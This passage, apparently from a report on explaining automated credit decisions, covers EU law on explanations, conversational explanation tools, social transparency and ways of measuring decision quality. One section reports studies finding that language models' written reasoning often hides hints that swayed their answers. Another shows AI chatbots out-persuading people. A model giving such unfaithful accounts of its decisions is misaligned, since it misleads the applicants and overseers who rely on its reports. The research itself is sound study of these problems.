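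There is little tested guidance on how to build such a process. *Contestable Camera Cars* draws on a framework based on a literature review, and reports that the framework was unvalidated and lacked examples practitioners could readily apply.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts when companies can make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely by automated means. When a company makes such a decision, applicants can generally ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

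In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) didn't give people a right to have a particular decision explained. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. They proposed counterfactual explanations partly as something companies could provide without waiting for the courts.

They also noticed that an applicant who contests a decision and gets a human to look at the case may have fewer rights afterwards. If a person makes the new decision, with or without the algorithm's help, it is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses the Article 22 safeguards against it. If the company corrects the data and lets the algorithm decide again, the safeguards remain.

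The EU's highest court settled the main question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good. One Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to give meaningful information about the logic involved, and another then asked the EU court what the company had to do.

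*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the Court's ruling in the case. Under the ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending someone the algorithm is not enough, because it isn't sufficiently concise or intelligible. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

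That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, so Wachter and colleagues were largely right about one form a useful explanation could take, although they were wrong about how the Court would read the law. The Court did not say that a counterfactual is enough on its own. A letter saying only that $5,000 more income would have been enough would leave out the debt and the years in the job, which the lender also used. The sum 10 − 6 + 1 = 5, with each number labelled and the pass mark beside it, would seem to meet the standard better, and a line about what would have changed the result would improve it further.

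Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, interprets the judgment as tying explanations to the rights that depend on them. If people have a right to contest a decision, the explanation must give them enough information to do so. This interpretation helps the applicant whose debt figure is wrong, who needs to see the recorded data more than any advice.

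### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have a large gap. If a loan officer sees the score and makes the final decision, the lender can say that the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It covers decisions that an organisation makes based on the output of certain high-risk systems, whether or not a person is involved. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

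It is less clear when people can rely on it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start when technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred fixed dates. The law they adopted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. For high-risk uses such as credit assessment, it moved the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

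Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's updated text marks no amendment to it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that the new regulation doesn't change the start dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address. Therefore, neither the proposal nor the final law postponed Article 86 itself, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

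The delay to the high-risk rules may still weaken Article 86 of the EU AI Act in practice. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply to credit assessment until December 2027. A lender could argue that its system is not legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that Parliament and the Council could have delayed the article too but did not.

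If a high-risk system is already in use before the December 2027 date, the AI Act will apply to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. On a literal reading, a bank that introduced its formula in 2026 and never redesigned it might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Whether retraining the same model on new data counts as a significant change is likely to be disputed.

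BEUC wants official guidelines under which organisations would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain, and help people move from an explanation to a formal complaint. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs has commissioned a manual on Article 86 for businesses, the *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), and a companion for consumers.

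An applicant whom a lender refuses in December 2026 has a fairly strong right to an explanation under the GDPR and the 2025 ruling if the score alone settled the decision. If an officer looked at the score and agreed with it, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 or on the consumer credit rules that Górski discusses. The applicant may be unable to tell which happened until the lender explains it.

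## Explanations given in conversation

A loan applicant whose refusal letter says that $5,000 more income would have been enough may wonder whether a better-paid job elsewhere would qualify them. The letter does not cover this, but a loan officer or a chatbot might be able to answer. In conversation, people can ask about their own situation, follow up on the answer and stop when they have heard enough. This fits Miller's account of explanation as a social exchange.

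Some people who use explanations at work strongly want to get them through dialogue. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers, all of whom already used tools such as LIME or SHAP. Asked what else explanations needed, 24 of the 26 brought up interactive dialogue themselves. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. Just as many wanted the system to report how accurate its explanations were. However, none of them spoke as a patient or a borrower. Part of the appeal for them was no longer having to write code to get explanations, which loan applicants never have to do.

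A chatbot can produce explanations in two ways. In the first, a language model only interprets the person's question, and ordinary software then runs SHAP or a counterfactual search and reports the result. In the second, the language model that made a decision also writes an account of why. A lender can check a computed explanation against the formula used to produce it, but the model's own account is more output from the same model, and it may be plausible without accurately describing how the model reached its decision.

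### From a question to a calculation

Some of the same researchers built TalkToModel, a system that computes its answers and is designed to work with any classifier that uses tabular data (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*). If the lender installed it, an officer could ask what would happen to applicants with less than two years in the job if they each earned $5,000 more.

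1. Before the officer asks anything, TalkToModel builds a small command language from a fixed set of operations and the lender's own input names. It also fills those names into template questions, which produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands, and trains a language model on them.
2. The language model translates the officer's question into a command: select the applicants with less than two years in the job, raise their income by $5,000, and predict the results. The system blocks any word that the command language doesn't allow at that point, so the command always runs.
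3. Ordinary code carries out the command on the lender's model and records.
4. The system puts the results into a prewritten sentence that also restates the group and the change.
5. If the officer then asks which input matters most "for them", another operation looks up the last group mentioned.

To answer that last question, TalkToModel has to choose between explanation techniques. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, adds small random amounts to the inputs that each explanation ranks highest, and measures how far the model's output moves:

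average change = mean of |f(x) − f(x + noise on the top-ranked inputs)|

It adds up these averages for the top input, the top two and so on, up to half the inputs, and keeps the explanation with the largest total. The lender's model has three inputs, so only the top one counts. Noise of the size Slack and colleagues used, about $500 or 18 days, changes the score by an average of 0.12 if the top input is debt, 0.08 if it is income and 0.04 if it is years in the job. It would therefore keep an explanation that ranks debt first.

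TalkToModel chooses between explanations so that users don't have to, but it relies on one particular definition of faithfulness. Its test measures how sensitive the model is to each input, which isn't quite what SHAP measures. An applicant who owes exactly the average amount has a SHAP value of zero for debt, so a correct SHAP explanation would rank debt last and lose to other explanations on this test.

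The translation step also made mistakes. The best language model produced exactly the right command for 63.5% of test questions about credit and 76.8% of those about diabetes, and did much worse on questions that needed a combination of operations missing from its training. A wrong command still runs, but it answers a different question from the one the officer asked. Restating the group in the reply at least gives the officer a chance to notice the mistake.

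Newer systems use general-purpose language models without special training. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tested six recent models on 343 requests about a heart disease classifier. The models chose the right operations and details for between 72% and 90% of the requests. When a request didn't specify a patient, some models answered about patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. A lender's chatbot with this fault could give an applicant the reasons for someone else's refusal.

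### Chat compared with dashboards

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard that offered similar explanations through charts and menus. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered ten questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool. Of the questions they attempted, the healthcare workers got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. The machine learning group got 100% and 62.5%. The typical answer took 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

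These differences are large, but the questions required people to look things up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for one person, and finding those inputs took several steps. Barbu and colleagues found something similar, although only five of their ten participants gave usable answers. Four of the five correctly identified the most important input for a particular patient when they used the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the input that mattered most across all patients.

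Deciding whether to follow a model is harder than finding a number. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Participants made a decision, saw the advice of a system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chat with menus of set questions, a version of that chat that compared the explanations with the participant's own reasons, or an open chat run by GPT-4.

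| What participants had besides the advice | Final decisions that were right | Switched when they were wrong and the system was right | Held firm when they were right and the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chat using their reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Explanations made people follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Overreliance increased most among GPT-4 users, who kept their own answer when the system was wrong significantly less often than dashboard users did. The GPT-4 group was also worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the inputs that most influenced the system's output.

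In their abstract, He and colleagues report that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference in either. They added the GPT-4 group after registering their hypotheses, so that comparison is exploratory. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model might explain a SHAP chart more clearly, or might only be more convincing without being clearer.

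Conversation did not help much in a smaller experiment either. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model for predicting bicycle rentals, with charts showing how it worked. Half could ask a chatbot about the charts, and the other half could read a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did but hardly differed in accuracy, in understanding the model or in spotting where it went wrong. The results are preliminary, and participants made only modest use of either kind of help. Still, a good page of frequently asked questions might serve a lender nearly as well as a chatbot.

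### A language model's account of itself

All these systems took their explanations from established techniques. Suppose the lender instead gives the whole application to a language model and asks it to decide. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an applicant could easily take this for a record of how the model reached its decision.

Researchers test a model's written reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment with six kinds of hint, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and builds on this experiment.

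Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly released weights, the newest of them from early 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and larger models were not consistently better. It also depended heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
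| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The two least acknowledged hints are the most worrying for the lender, because an application file might well contain an earlier refusal or a senior officer's opinion. A language model could follow either one and then write a sensible paragraph attributing the decision to debt.

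Young reports an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. This doesn't show that models have become much more honest since 2025, because Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. Judging the same 10,276 cases a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The tests show that omissions are common, but a lender can't rely on them to estimate the rate for its own system.

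People who see only the final answer may learn even less. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the information, but the prompts asked only for a choice of answer, so brevity could explain some of the gap.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports the same kind of problem on ordinary test questions, without artificial hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Written reasoning is more dependable when a model needs it to reach the answer, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A model can probably turn down a loan application without much written reasoning, so its explanation of that decision may be less dependable than its reasoning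 for a long calculation.

An AI model's explanations of its own answers can make people overconfident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after reading its explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, found that explanations written by a language model can help people answer questions correctly. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5%, better than the model alone and better than people who read experts' explanations. However,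 people who saw the language model's explanations still corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes.

An explanation of an LSAT answer can be useful even if it is unfaithful to how the model reached that answer, because readers can check for themselves whether the answer follows from the argument. But a loan applicant needs to know why the model made its decision. If the language model refused the loan because of an officer's note, a sound argument about debt would lead the applicant to contest the wrong thing.

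### Explaining without persuading

A convincing chatbot may also talk people out of reasonable objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and human experts could change people's views on British policy issues. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance.

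Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at telling when a partner's claims were false.

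These systems were instructed to persuade, and nobody would give that instruction to a system meant to explain decisions. But the lender benefits when customers do not complain. If it adjusts its chatbot to raise satisfaction scores or reduce appeals, it could unintentionally make the chatbot persuasive. The applicant would quickly receive many facts about credit risk, politely presented, and might give up on a complaint about a debt they had already repaid.

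Short replies are an obvious precaution, and they are less of a drawback in conversation than in a letter because the applicant can ask for more. But they are not enough, since the slowed-down AI system still moved opinions about as far as the coached debaters, who moved them 9.7 points. The lender should also test whether its chatbot discourages justified complaints. It could show volunteers refusals based on a wrong debt figure, have some use the chatbot and others read a plain letter, and count how many in each group object. If fewer chatbot users object, the chatbot is doing harm, even if they like it.

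### Safeguards in the design

Tying answers to computed explanations prevents the language model from inventing reasons. Barbu and colleagues take this furthest. In their system, the language model chooses the calculation and describes what it is about to do, and ordinary software displays the results. The model never receives those results, so it can't misreport or discuss them. Results from He and colleagues show that people can rely too much on a system even when its explanations come from real calculations.

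Another safeguard is to link each statement to evidence. Barbu and colleagues cite a study in which 30 healthcare professionals used a chat system that linked its explanations of diabetes risk to scientific research, and the links helped them judge how far to trust it. However, research showing that weight matters in diabetes does not show how a model used a patient's weight. For the applicant, the most useful link would lead to the lender's record of the debt.

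Stating uncertainty did little good in the LSAT experiment. People who saw the model's predicted probabilities were slightly less accurate than people who saw only its answers. They caught more of its errors (35% against 27.5%) but accepted fewer of its correct answers (55% against 62.5%). Those probabilities applied to the model's answers, whereas the doctors and policy researchers had asked how accurate the explanations were, a figure that is harder to produce.

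The most promising results come from telling people what an explanation can't show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. Participants correctly understood what the explanations showed, but rarely noticed when the explanations couldn't answer a question. One person saw that three inputs had counted against the applicant and concluded that all three should increase. A lender who followed that reasoning would tell the applicant to take on more debt. Adding a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot didn't reliably correct such mistakes, because neither showed people where their reasoning had gone wrong.

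Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the person's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and offers one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who later answered questions about new cases without its help. Among those who had seen feature attributions, people who had no chatbot got 49.3% of answers right, compared with 61.5% for those whose chatbot only pointed out the explanation's limits and 76.0% for those who had the full version.

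The right answer to six of the ten questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", so some participants may just have learned to choose it more often. But general caution wouldn't explain why they also did better on the questions that the attributions could answer (80.4% right against 67.6%). The experiment had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that the warnings matter more than the conversation comes mainly from the nine interviews.

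### Who designs the conversation

Those nine people influenced the chatbot through their mistakes, and the researchers decided how to respond to those mistakes. This is human-centred design, as is most work on explaining language models. *Less or More* (2025) describes a project in which Sun and colleagues studied what people need explained about models that write code. They proposed documentation, signs of uncertainty, displays of what the model attends to, and information about how other people use the model.

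There seem to be few examples of users designing a language model's explanations themselves. The workshop in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) comes fairly close. Learners tried a chat system called ChatWise, identified what they needed from it, sketched a better version and criticised one another's designs. But they focused on how the system should support their learning rather than how it should explain its answers.

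The same format would suit a lender's chatbot. Refused applicants could try a draft, bring the questions it handled badly, and sketch what should happen next. They might well want it to show the recorded debt and explain how to appeal before it advises them to earn more. A lender hoping for fewer appeals is unlikely to choose that order unprompted.

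## Explaining the organisation around the model

A chatbot that reported every calculation correctly could still leave a loan officer unsure what to do with a score of 5. The officer might want to know things that aren't in the formula, such as whether colleagues have approved applicants with that score, why they did, and whether those borrowers repaid.

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a technology company that spent $5 million on an AI system to recommend prices to its sales staff. The system was 90% accurate, and it showed the three most important inputs and a confidence range beside each price. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful. The company brought in one of the researchers, who concluded with colleagues that the problem was partly social. Low use doesn't show what was missing, since sellers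 may dislike software that sets their prices. But an experienced seller interviewed for *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) called a similar tool's explanation "gibberish that the engineers will understand", and could use the tool only because other sellers had filled in the background on a potential client.

### Who did what, when and why

*Expanding Explainability* proposes social transparency, which means showing people how others have used an AI system's output. In four workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies discussed what they would want to know about other users of the same system. They settled on who did what with its advice, when, and why. At the lender, an invented record of earlier applicants who scored 5 might look like this:

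| Who | What they did and what happened | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officer | Approved the loan, and the borrower repaid | March 2024 | The applicant had changed jobs for better pay |
| New officer | Refused the loan | June 2025 | Saw no reason to disagree with the score |
| Branch manager | Approved the loan, and the borrower defaulted | May 2025 | The applicant was a long-standing customer |

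Ehsan and colleagues then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems. Eight were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each played a salesperson choosing a price for a client. An imaginary AI system recommended $100 and listed the inputs behind that figure, such as the cost price and sales quotas. Participants named their own price and rated their confidence in it out of 10. They then saw how many colleagues had sold at the recommended price, followed by the records of three colleagues, one of them a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

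After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Several said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more.

The records clearly influenced participants, but the client was invented, so nobody can say whether the new prices were better. Everyone saw the same records, including the director's discount, and the standard deviation of the prices fell from $57.20 to $15.80. Participants may have learned the same useful facts, or they may have copied the director. Some said the discount gave them permission to offer one too. A security analyst said that acting is less frightening when at least one colleague has done something similar, because the two share the risk. That reassurance would make a fearful officer more willing to override the score, whether or not overriding it was right.

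Colleagues' records explain what people did with an output, not why the model produced it. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue that explanations should cover both the people and the model. They point out that an organisation can add these records without opening or changing the model, which is useful with large language models that run on another company's servers. But the records can't replace an account of the model. If counting years in the job is unfair to young applicants, officers' comments might never mention it, however many there are.

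### The costs of showing colleagues' decisions

Mistakes can spread through these records. If one officer wrongly refuses an applicant, a colleague with a similar case may see the refusal and follow it. The next officer then sees two refusals and may take them for independent opinions, although the second copied the first. Interviewees expected this kind of groupthink, and one considered it especially serious in hiring. They also expected people to defer to senior colleagues and friends. The study did not measure any of these effects.

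Lending records would also be biased, because they would show which overrides ended in default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Officers who learned from these records would therefore tend to become more cautious, even if they were already refusing too many people.

An auditor could use the records to reconstruct a decision, but a manager could also use them to count how often each officer disagrees with the score. Officers who expected this might stop overriding the score, or write down the reasons they thought the manager wanted to read. The security analyst who welcomed such records for investigating attacks also warned about employers who like to watch their staff. Most of the salespeople were happy with full visibility, but many participants from healthcare and government services had concerns about showing names and photographs.

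Leaving out names might not make the records much less useful. Participants ranked what happened and why as the most useful items, well ahead of who and when. Several suggested showing only general profiles, such as a person's position. However, in a branch with three officers, a job title can easily reveal who someone is, and without a name, colleagues don't know whom to ask for more detail. Past applicants need protection too. If an officer approved a loan because a divorce explained the applicant's debts, a comment giving that reason would reveal the divorce to every colleague who opened the record.

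Three records fit on a screen, but a large lender would soon have thousands. Interviewees suggested summarising the records or showing them only on request. A summary such as "70% of officers refused" is quick to read but leaves out the reasons, so an officer learns little from it beyond what the majority chose. The lender would also have to mark the records that predate any change to the formula, and persuade busy officers to write useful comments.

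### Showing where a system doesn't fit

Colleagues' comments reveal a blind spot only after somebody has run into it. Seamful design is meant to find blind spots earlier. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) defines a seam as a mismatch between what designers assumed about an AI system and the conditions in which people use it. The idea comes from research on computing in everyday surroundings, where designers usually tried to make technology "seamless" by hiding such mismatches. A map of weak Wi-Fi spots in a house shows them instead, which helps people decide where to sit.

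The paper's main example came from conversations with loan officers. A bank's system rejects a good customer who has four active loans. The officer looks at the inputs behind the rejection and sees nothing odd. But the bank last updated the system in 2020, when the limit was three loans, and new regulations raised it to five the next year. An officer who knew this could ask for a manual review. A feature attribution could be entirely faithful here and still not help, because it would show that the system used the number of loans, but not that the limit was outdated.

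Designers can't show people every mismatch. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining the inner workings of AI models to non-experts, cites Inman and Ribes for the point that no system reveals everything, so designers have to choose what to reveal.

Suppose the lender fitted its formula to borrowers in a region where most jobs are permanent, then opened branches in a tourist area where many people sign a new contract every year. The refused applicant has worked at the same hotel there for eight years, but the form counts only the current contract. The score is therefore still 5. With all eight years it would be 10 − 6 + 8 = 12. The process in *Seamful XAI* could uncover this problem before the branches open:

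1. Staff imagine what could go wrong. One answer is that the lender will refuse hotel workers who would have repaid.
2. They ask what they would do if they wanted to cause that failure. They go through six stages, namely data collection, training, testing, data entry, use of the output, and updates. For each mismatch they find, they write down what the designers expected and what really happens.
3. They decide what officers should see. A mismatch is worth showing if it helps an officer act on the score, justify rejecting it, or use it in a way the designers hadn't planned.

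| What the lender expected | What happens in the tourist area | Stage | Show it to officers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short time in a job means an unsteady income | Many people with steady incomes sign a new contract every year | Data collection | Yes, so that they can ask about earlier contracts |
| The form records total time with an employer | It records only the current contract | Data entry | Yes, until the lender changes the form |
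| Analysts know how often the formula is wrong | They tested it only on borrowers from the first region | Testing | Yes, as a reason to review near misses |
| Scores appear immediately | They take ten seconds | Use of the output | No, because the delay doesn't affect the decision |

An officer who sees these notes could treat a 5 as a reason to look at the applicant's earlier contracts. The notes don't show that 12 is the right score, because nobody has checked whether eight yearly contracts predict repayment as well as eight years in a permanent job. The lender should also correct whatever it can, since a better form would help every applicant, while a warning helps only those whose officer acts on it. In *Seamful XAI*, the warnings are for loan officers, so an applicant who wants to contest a refusal might never learn about the mismatch.

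Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people, including designers, data scientists, researchers and five loan officers, in sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average. Only one participant already knew about seamful design. The participants identified 85 mismatches and chose to reveal 47. Thirty-five of the 47 arose after the system was in use, so a team that examined only its data and training would have missed most of them. One loan officer pointed out that reports from different credit bureaus may conflict.

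Every participant found at least one mismatch, but the researchers had given them sample failures and sample mismatches to start from. Participants praised the process, but nobody used the resulting warnings to make real loan decisions. Participants foresaw arguments within companies, because a product team might want to hide something that an ethics team wanted to show. One participant wanted to know how many decisions each mismatch affected. Loan officers would need that information too, because someone who reads only that the formula comes from another region might ignore either the formula or the warning.

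### Accidental harm and deliberate deception

A lender that chooses what to reveal can also choose to mislead. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) distinguishes dark patterns, which are designed to trick people, from "explainability pitfalls", which are harms that designers neither intended nor expected. Its example of a pitfall is the robot that seemed intelligent because of its unlabelled numbers, which the researchers had displayed in good faith. Someone who had read their results could deliberately create the same effect with made-up numbers.

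The lender might show its score as 5.00 for neatness and find that officers question it less. If it then kept the decimals for that reason, the pitfall would become a dark pattern, even though the display stayed the same. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that companies could use their knowledge of people's biases to design explanations that win unwarranted trust, and compares this to the tricks attackers use to obtain sensitive data. This warning isn't evidence of how often companies do so.

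The two problems need different remedies, although an applicant loses the loan either way. Designers can discover pitfalls by testing explanations on people, and Ehsan and Riedl also recommend explanations that prompt users to reflect before accepting an output. Testing won't stop a company that wants to mislead people, and may help it find the most effective way to do so. Someone outside the company would have to compare the explanation with the system. Seamful design needs the same scrutiny, because a lender could disclose the problem with hotel contracts but not how its formula treats young people.

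### A year in a hospital

The most substantial test of social transparency in a working system comes from radiation oncology. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators during the first year of a commercial AI tool at a five-site hospital system. The tool drafts radiation treatment plans, which staff can adjust. Planning became 15% faster, but within a few months some people admitted accepting plans without knowing why the tool had suggested them.

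When staff asked for better explanations and a way to avoid relying on the radiotherapy tool too much, the researchers added a panel beside its dose predictions. The panel showed who had done what to a treatment plan, when, and why. This suits radiotherapy because several plans can be valid for the same patient, and specialists judge together which to use. Only clinicians could see the records, which were kept separate from performance data, and they could hide their names. Clinicians considered this "safe enough" and said that their habit of challenging one another limited groupthink. A bank where junior officers rarely contradict their manager couldn't rely on the same safeguard.

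Ehsan and colleagues report that the panel helped clinicians deal with overreliance and keep thinking critically. Their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and observation at one organisation, which are better for learning how people experience a tool than for measuring how many bad plans they catch. The researchers also cite earlier uses of social transparency in sales, cybersecurity and finance. Seamful design has been tested less. The hospital's panel showed colleagues' decisions rather than a list of mismatches that staff had worked out in advance, and there seems to be no comparable year-long study of people working with such a list.

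## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with it and without it. The hospital study did not make this comparison, and many researchers measure something easier instead. A lender testing a panel that explains scores to its loan officers could choose among five measures.

| Measure | What the lender would ask or count | What it can miss |
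|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Do officers like the panel and trust the score? | Officers may like a panel that makes errors harder to see |
| Understanding | Can officers say what the formula counts and leaves out? | Knowing the rule doesn't show which scores are wrong |
| Ability to predict the model | Can officers guess an applicant's score? | A correctly guessed score can still be a bad one |
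| Appropriate reliance | Do officers follow good scores and override bad ones? | Someone who rejects bad advice may still decide wrongly |
| Accuracy of the final decision | How many decisions are right? | Accuracy can rise just because officers obey a better system |

Satisfaction, understanding and prediction are easy to measure because the lender doesn't need to know which scores were wrong. To measure reliance and accuracy, the lender needs past applicants whose outcomes it knows, and those are mostly people it approved. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates predicting what a model will do from judging whether a given answer is correct, which is what people have to do when they use a model. An officer who has memorised the weights 2, −3 and 1 can calculate any applicant's score without knowing whether that applicant will repay.

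### Team accuracy

The accuracy of the final decisions depends on how often the AI is right (a), how often the final decision is right when the AI is right (p), and how often it is right when the AI is wrong (q):

team accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Suppose the lender's score is right for 80% of applicants. Officers reach the right decision for 95% of the applicants whose score is right and 15% of those whose score is wrong. Two explanations might change those figures as follows.

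| What officers see | p | q | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| An explanation that makes them agree more | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| An explanation that helps them spot errors | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

With no explanation, the lender would do slightly better by following the score automatically. The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by a point, and a researcher who compared only officers with and without it could report a success. But officers who always agreed with the score would have a p of 1 and a q of 0, which gives an accuracy of 0.80 again. Agreeing more often can raise a team's accuracy to that of the AI, but to exceed it, people have to catch some of the AI's mistakes.

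A person and an AI system achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. They beat the AI if the mistakes people correct outnumber the good answers they spoil:

(1 − a) × q > a × (1 − p)

If the lender's score is 80% accurate and officers wrongly override 5% of correct scores, they must fix more than 20% of the incorrect ones to be more accurate than the score alone. If the score were 95% accurate and officers still overrode 5% of correct scores, they would have to fix more than 95% of the incorrect ones. Better AI therefore makes complementarity harder to reach, unless people also become much more careful about when they disagree.

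Panigutti and colleagues gave healthcare providers only correct suggestions, so their experiment can't show how providers respond to wrong ones. A loan-application study by He and colleagues included wrong advice. No group got more than 67% of the decisions right, although always following the system would have given 70%.

The formula gives every mistake the same weight. But a lender may lose much more on a default than it earns on a good loan, and an applicant cares about wrongful refusals. The lender should at least count bad approvals and wrongful refusals separately before comparing two panels.

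Two people can rely on an AI equally appropriately and still differ in accuracy, so measuring appropriate reliance can't fully substitute for measuring accuracy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Two people, Avery and Blake, can always tell whether it is right. Without help, Avery gets 80% of images right and Blake gets 50%. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but Avery's accuracy with the AI is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while Blake's is 55%.

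In their other example, two loan applications are identical and the AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate for one borrower and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it is likely to do better than they would. This definition is fairer to the loan officer but harder to score, because the researcher has to estimate whether the person or the AI was likely to do better, given the information available at the time.

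### Measures that point in different directions

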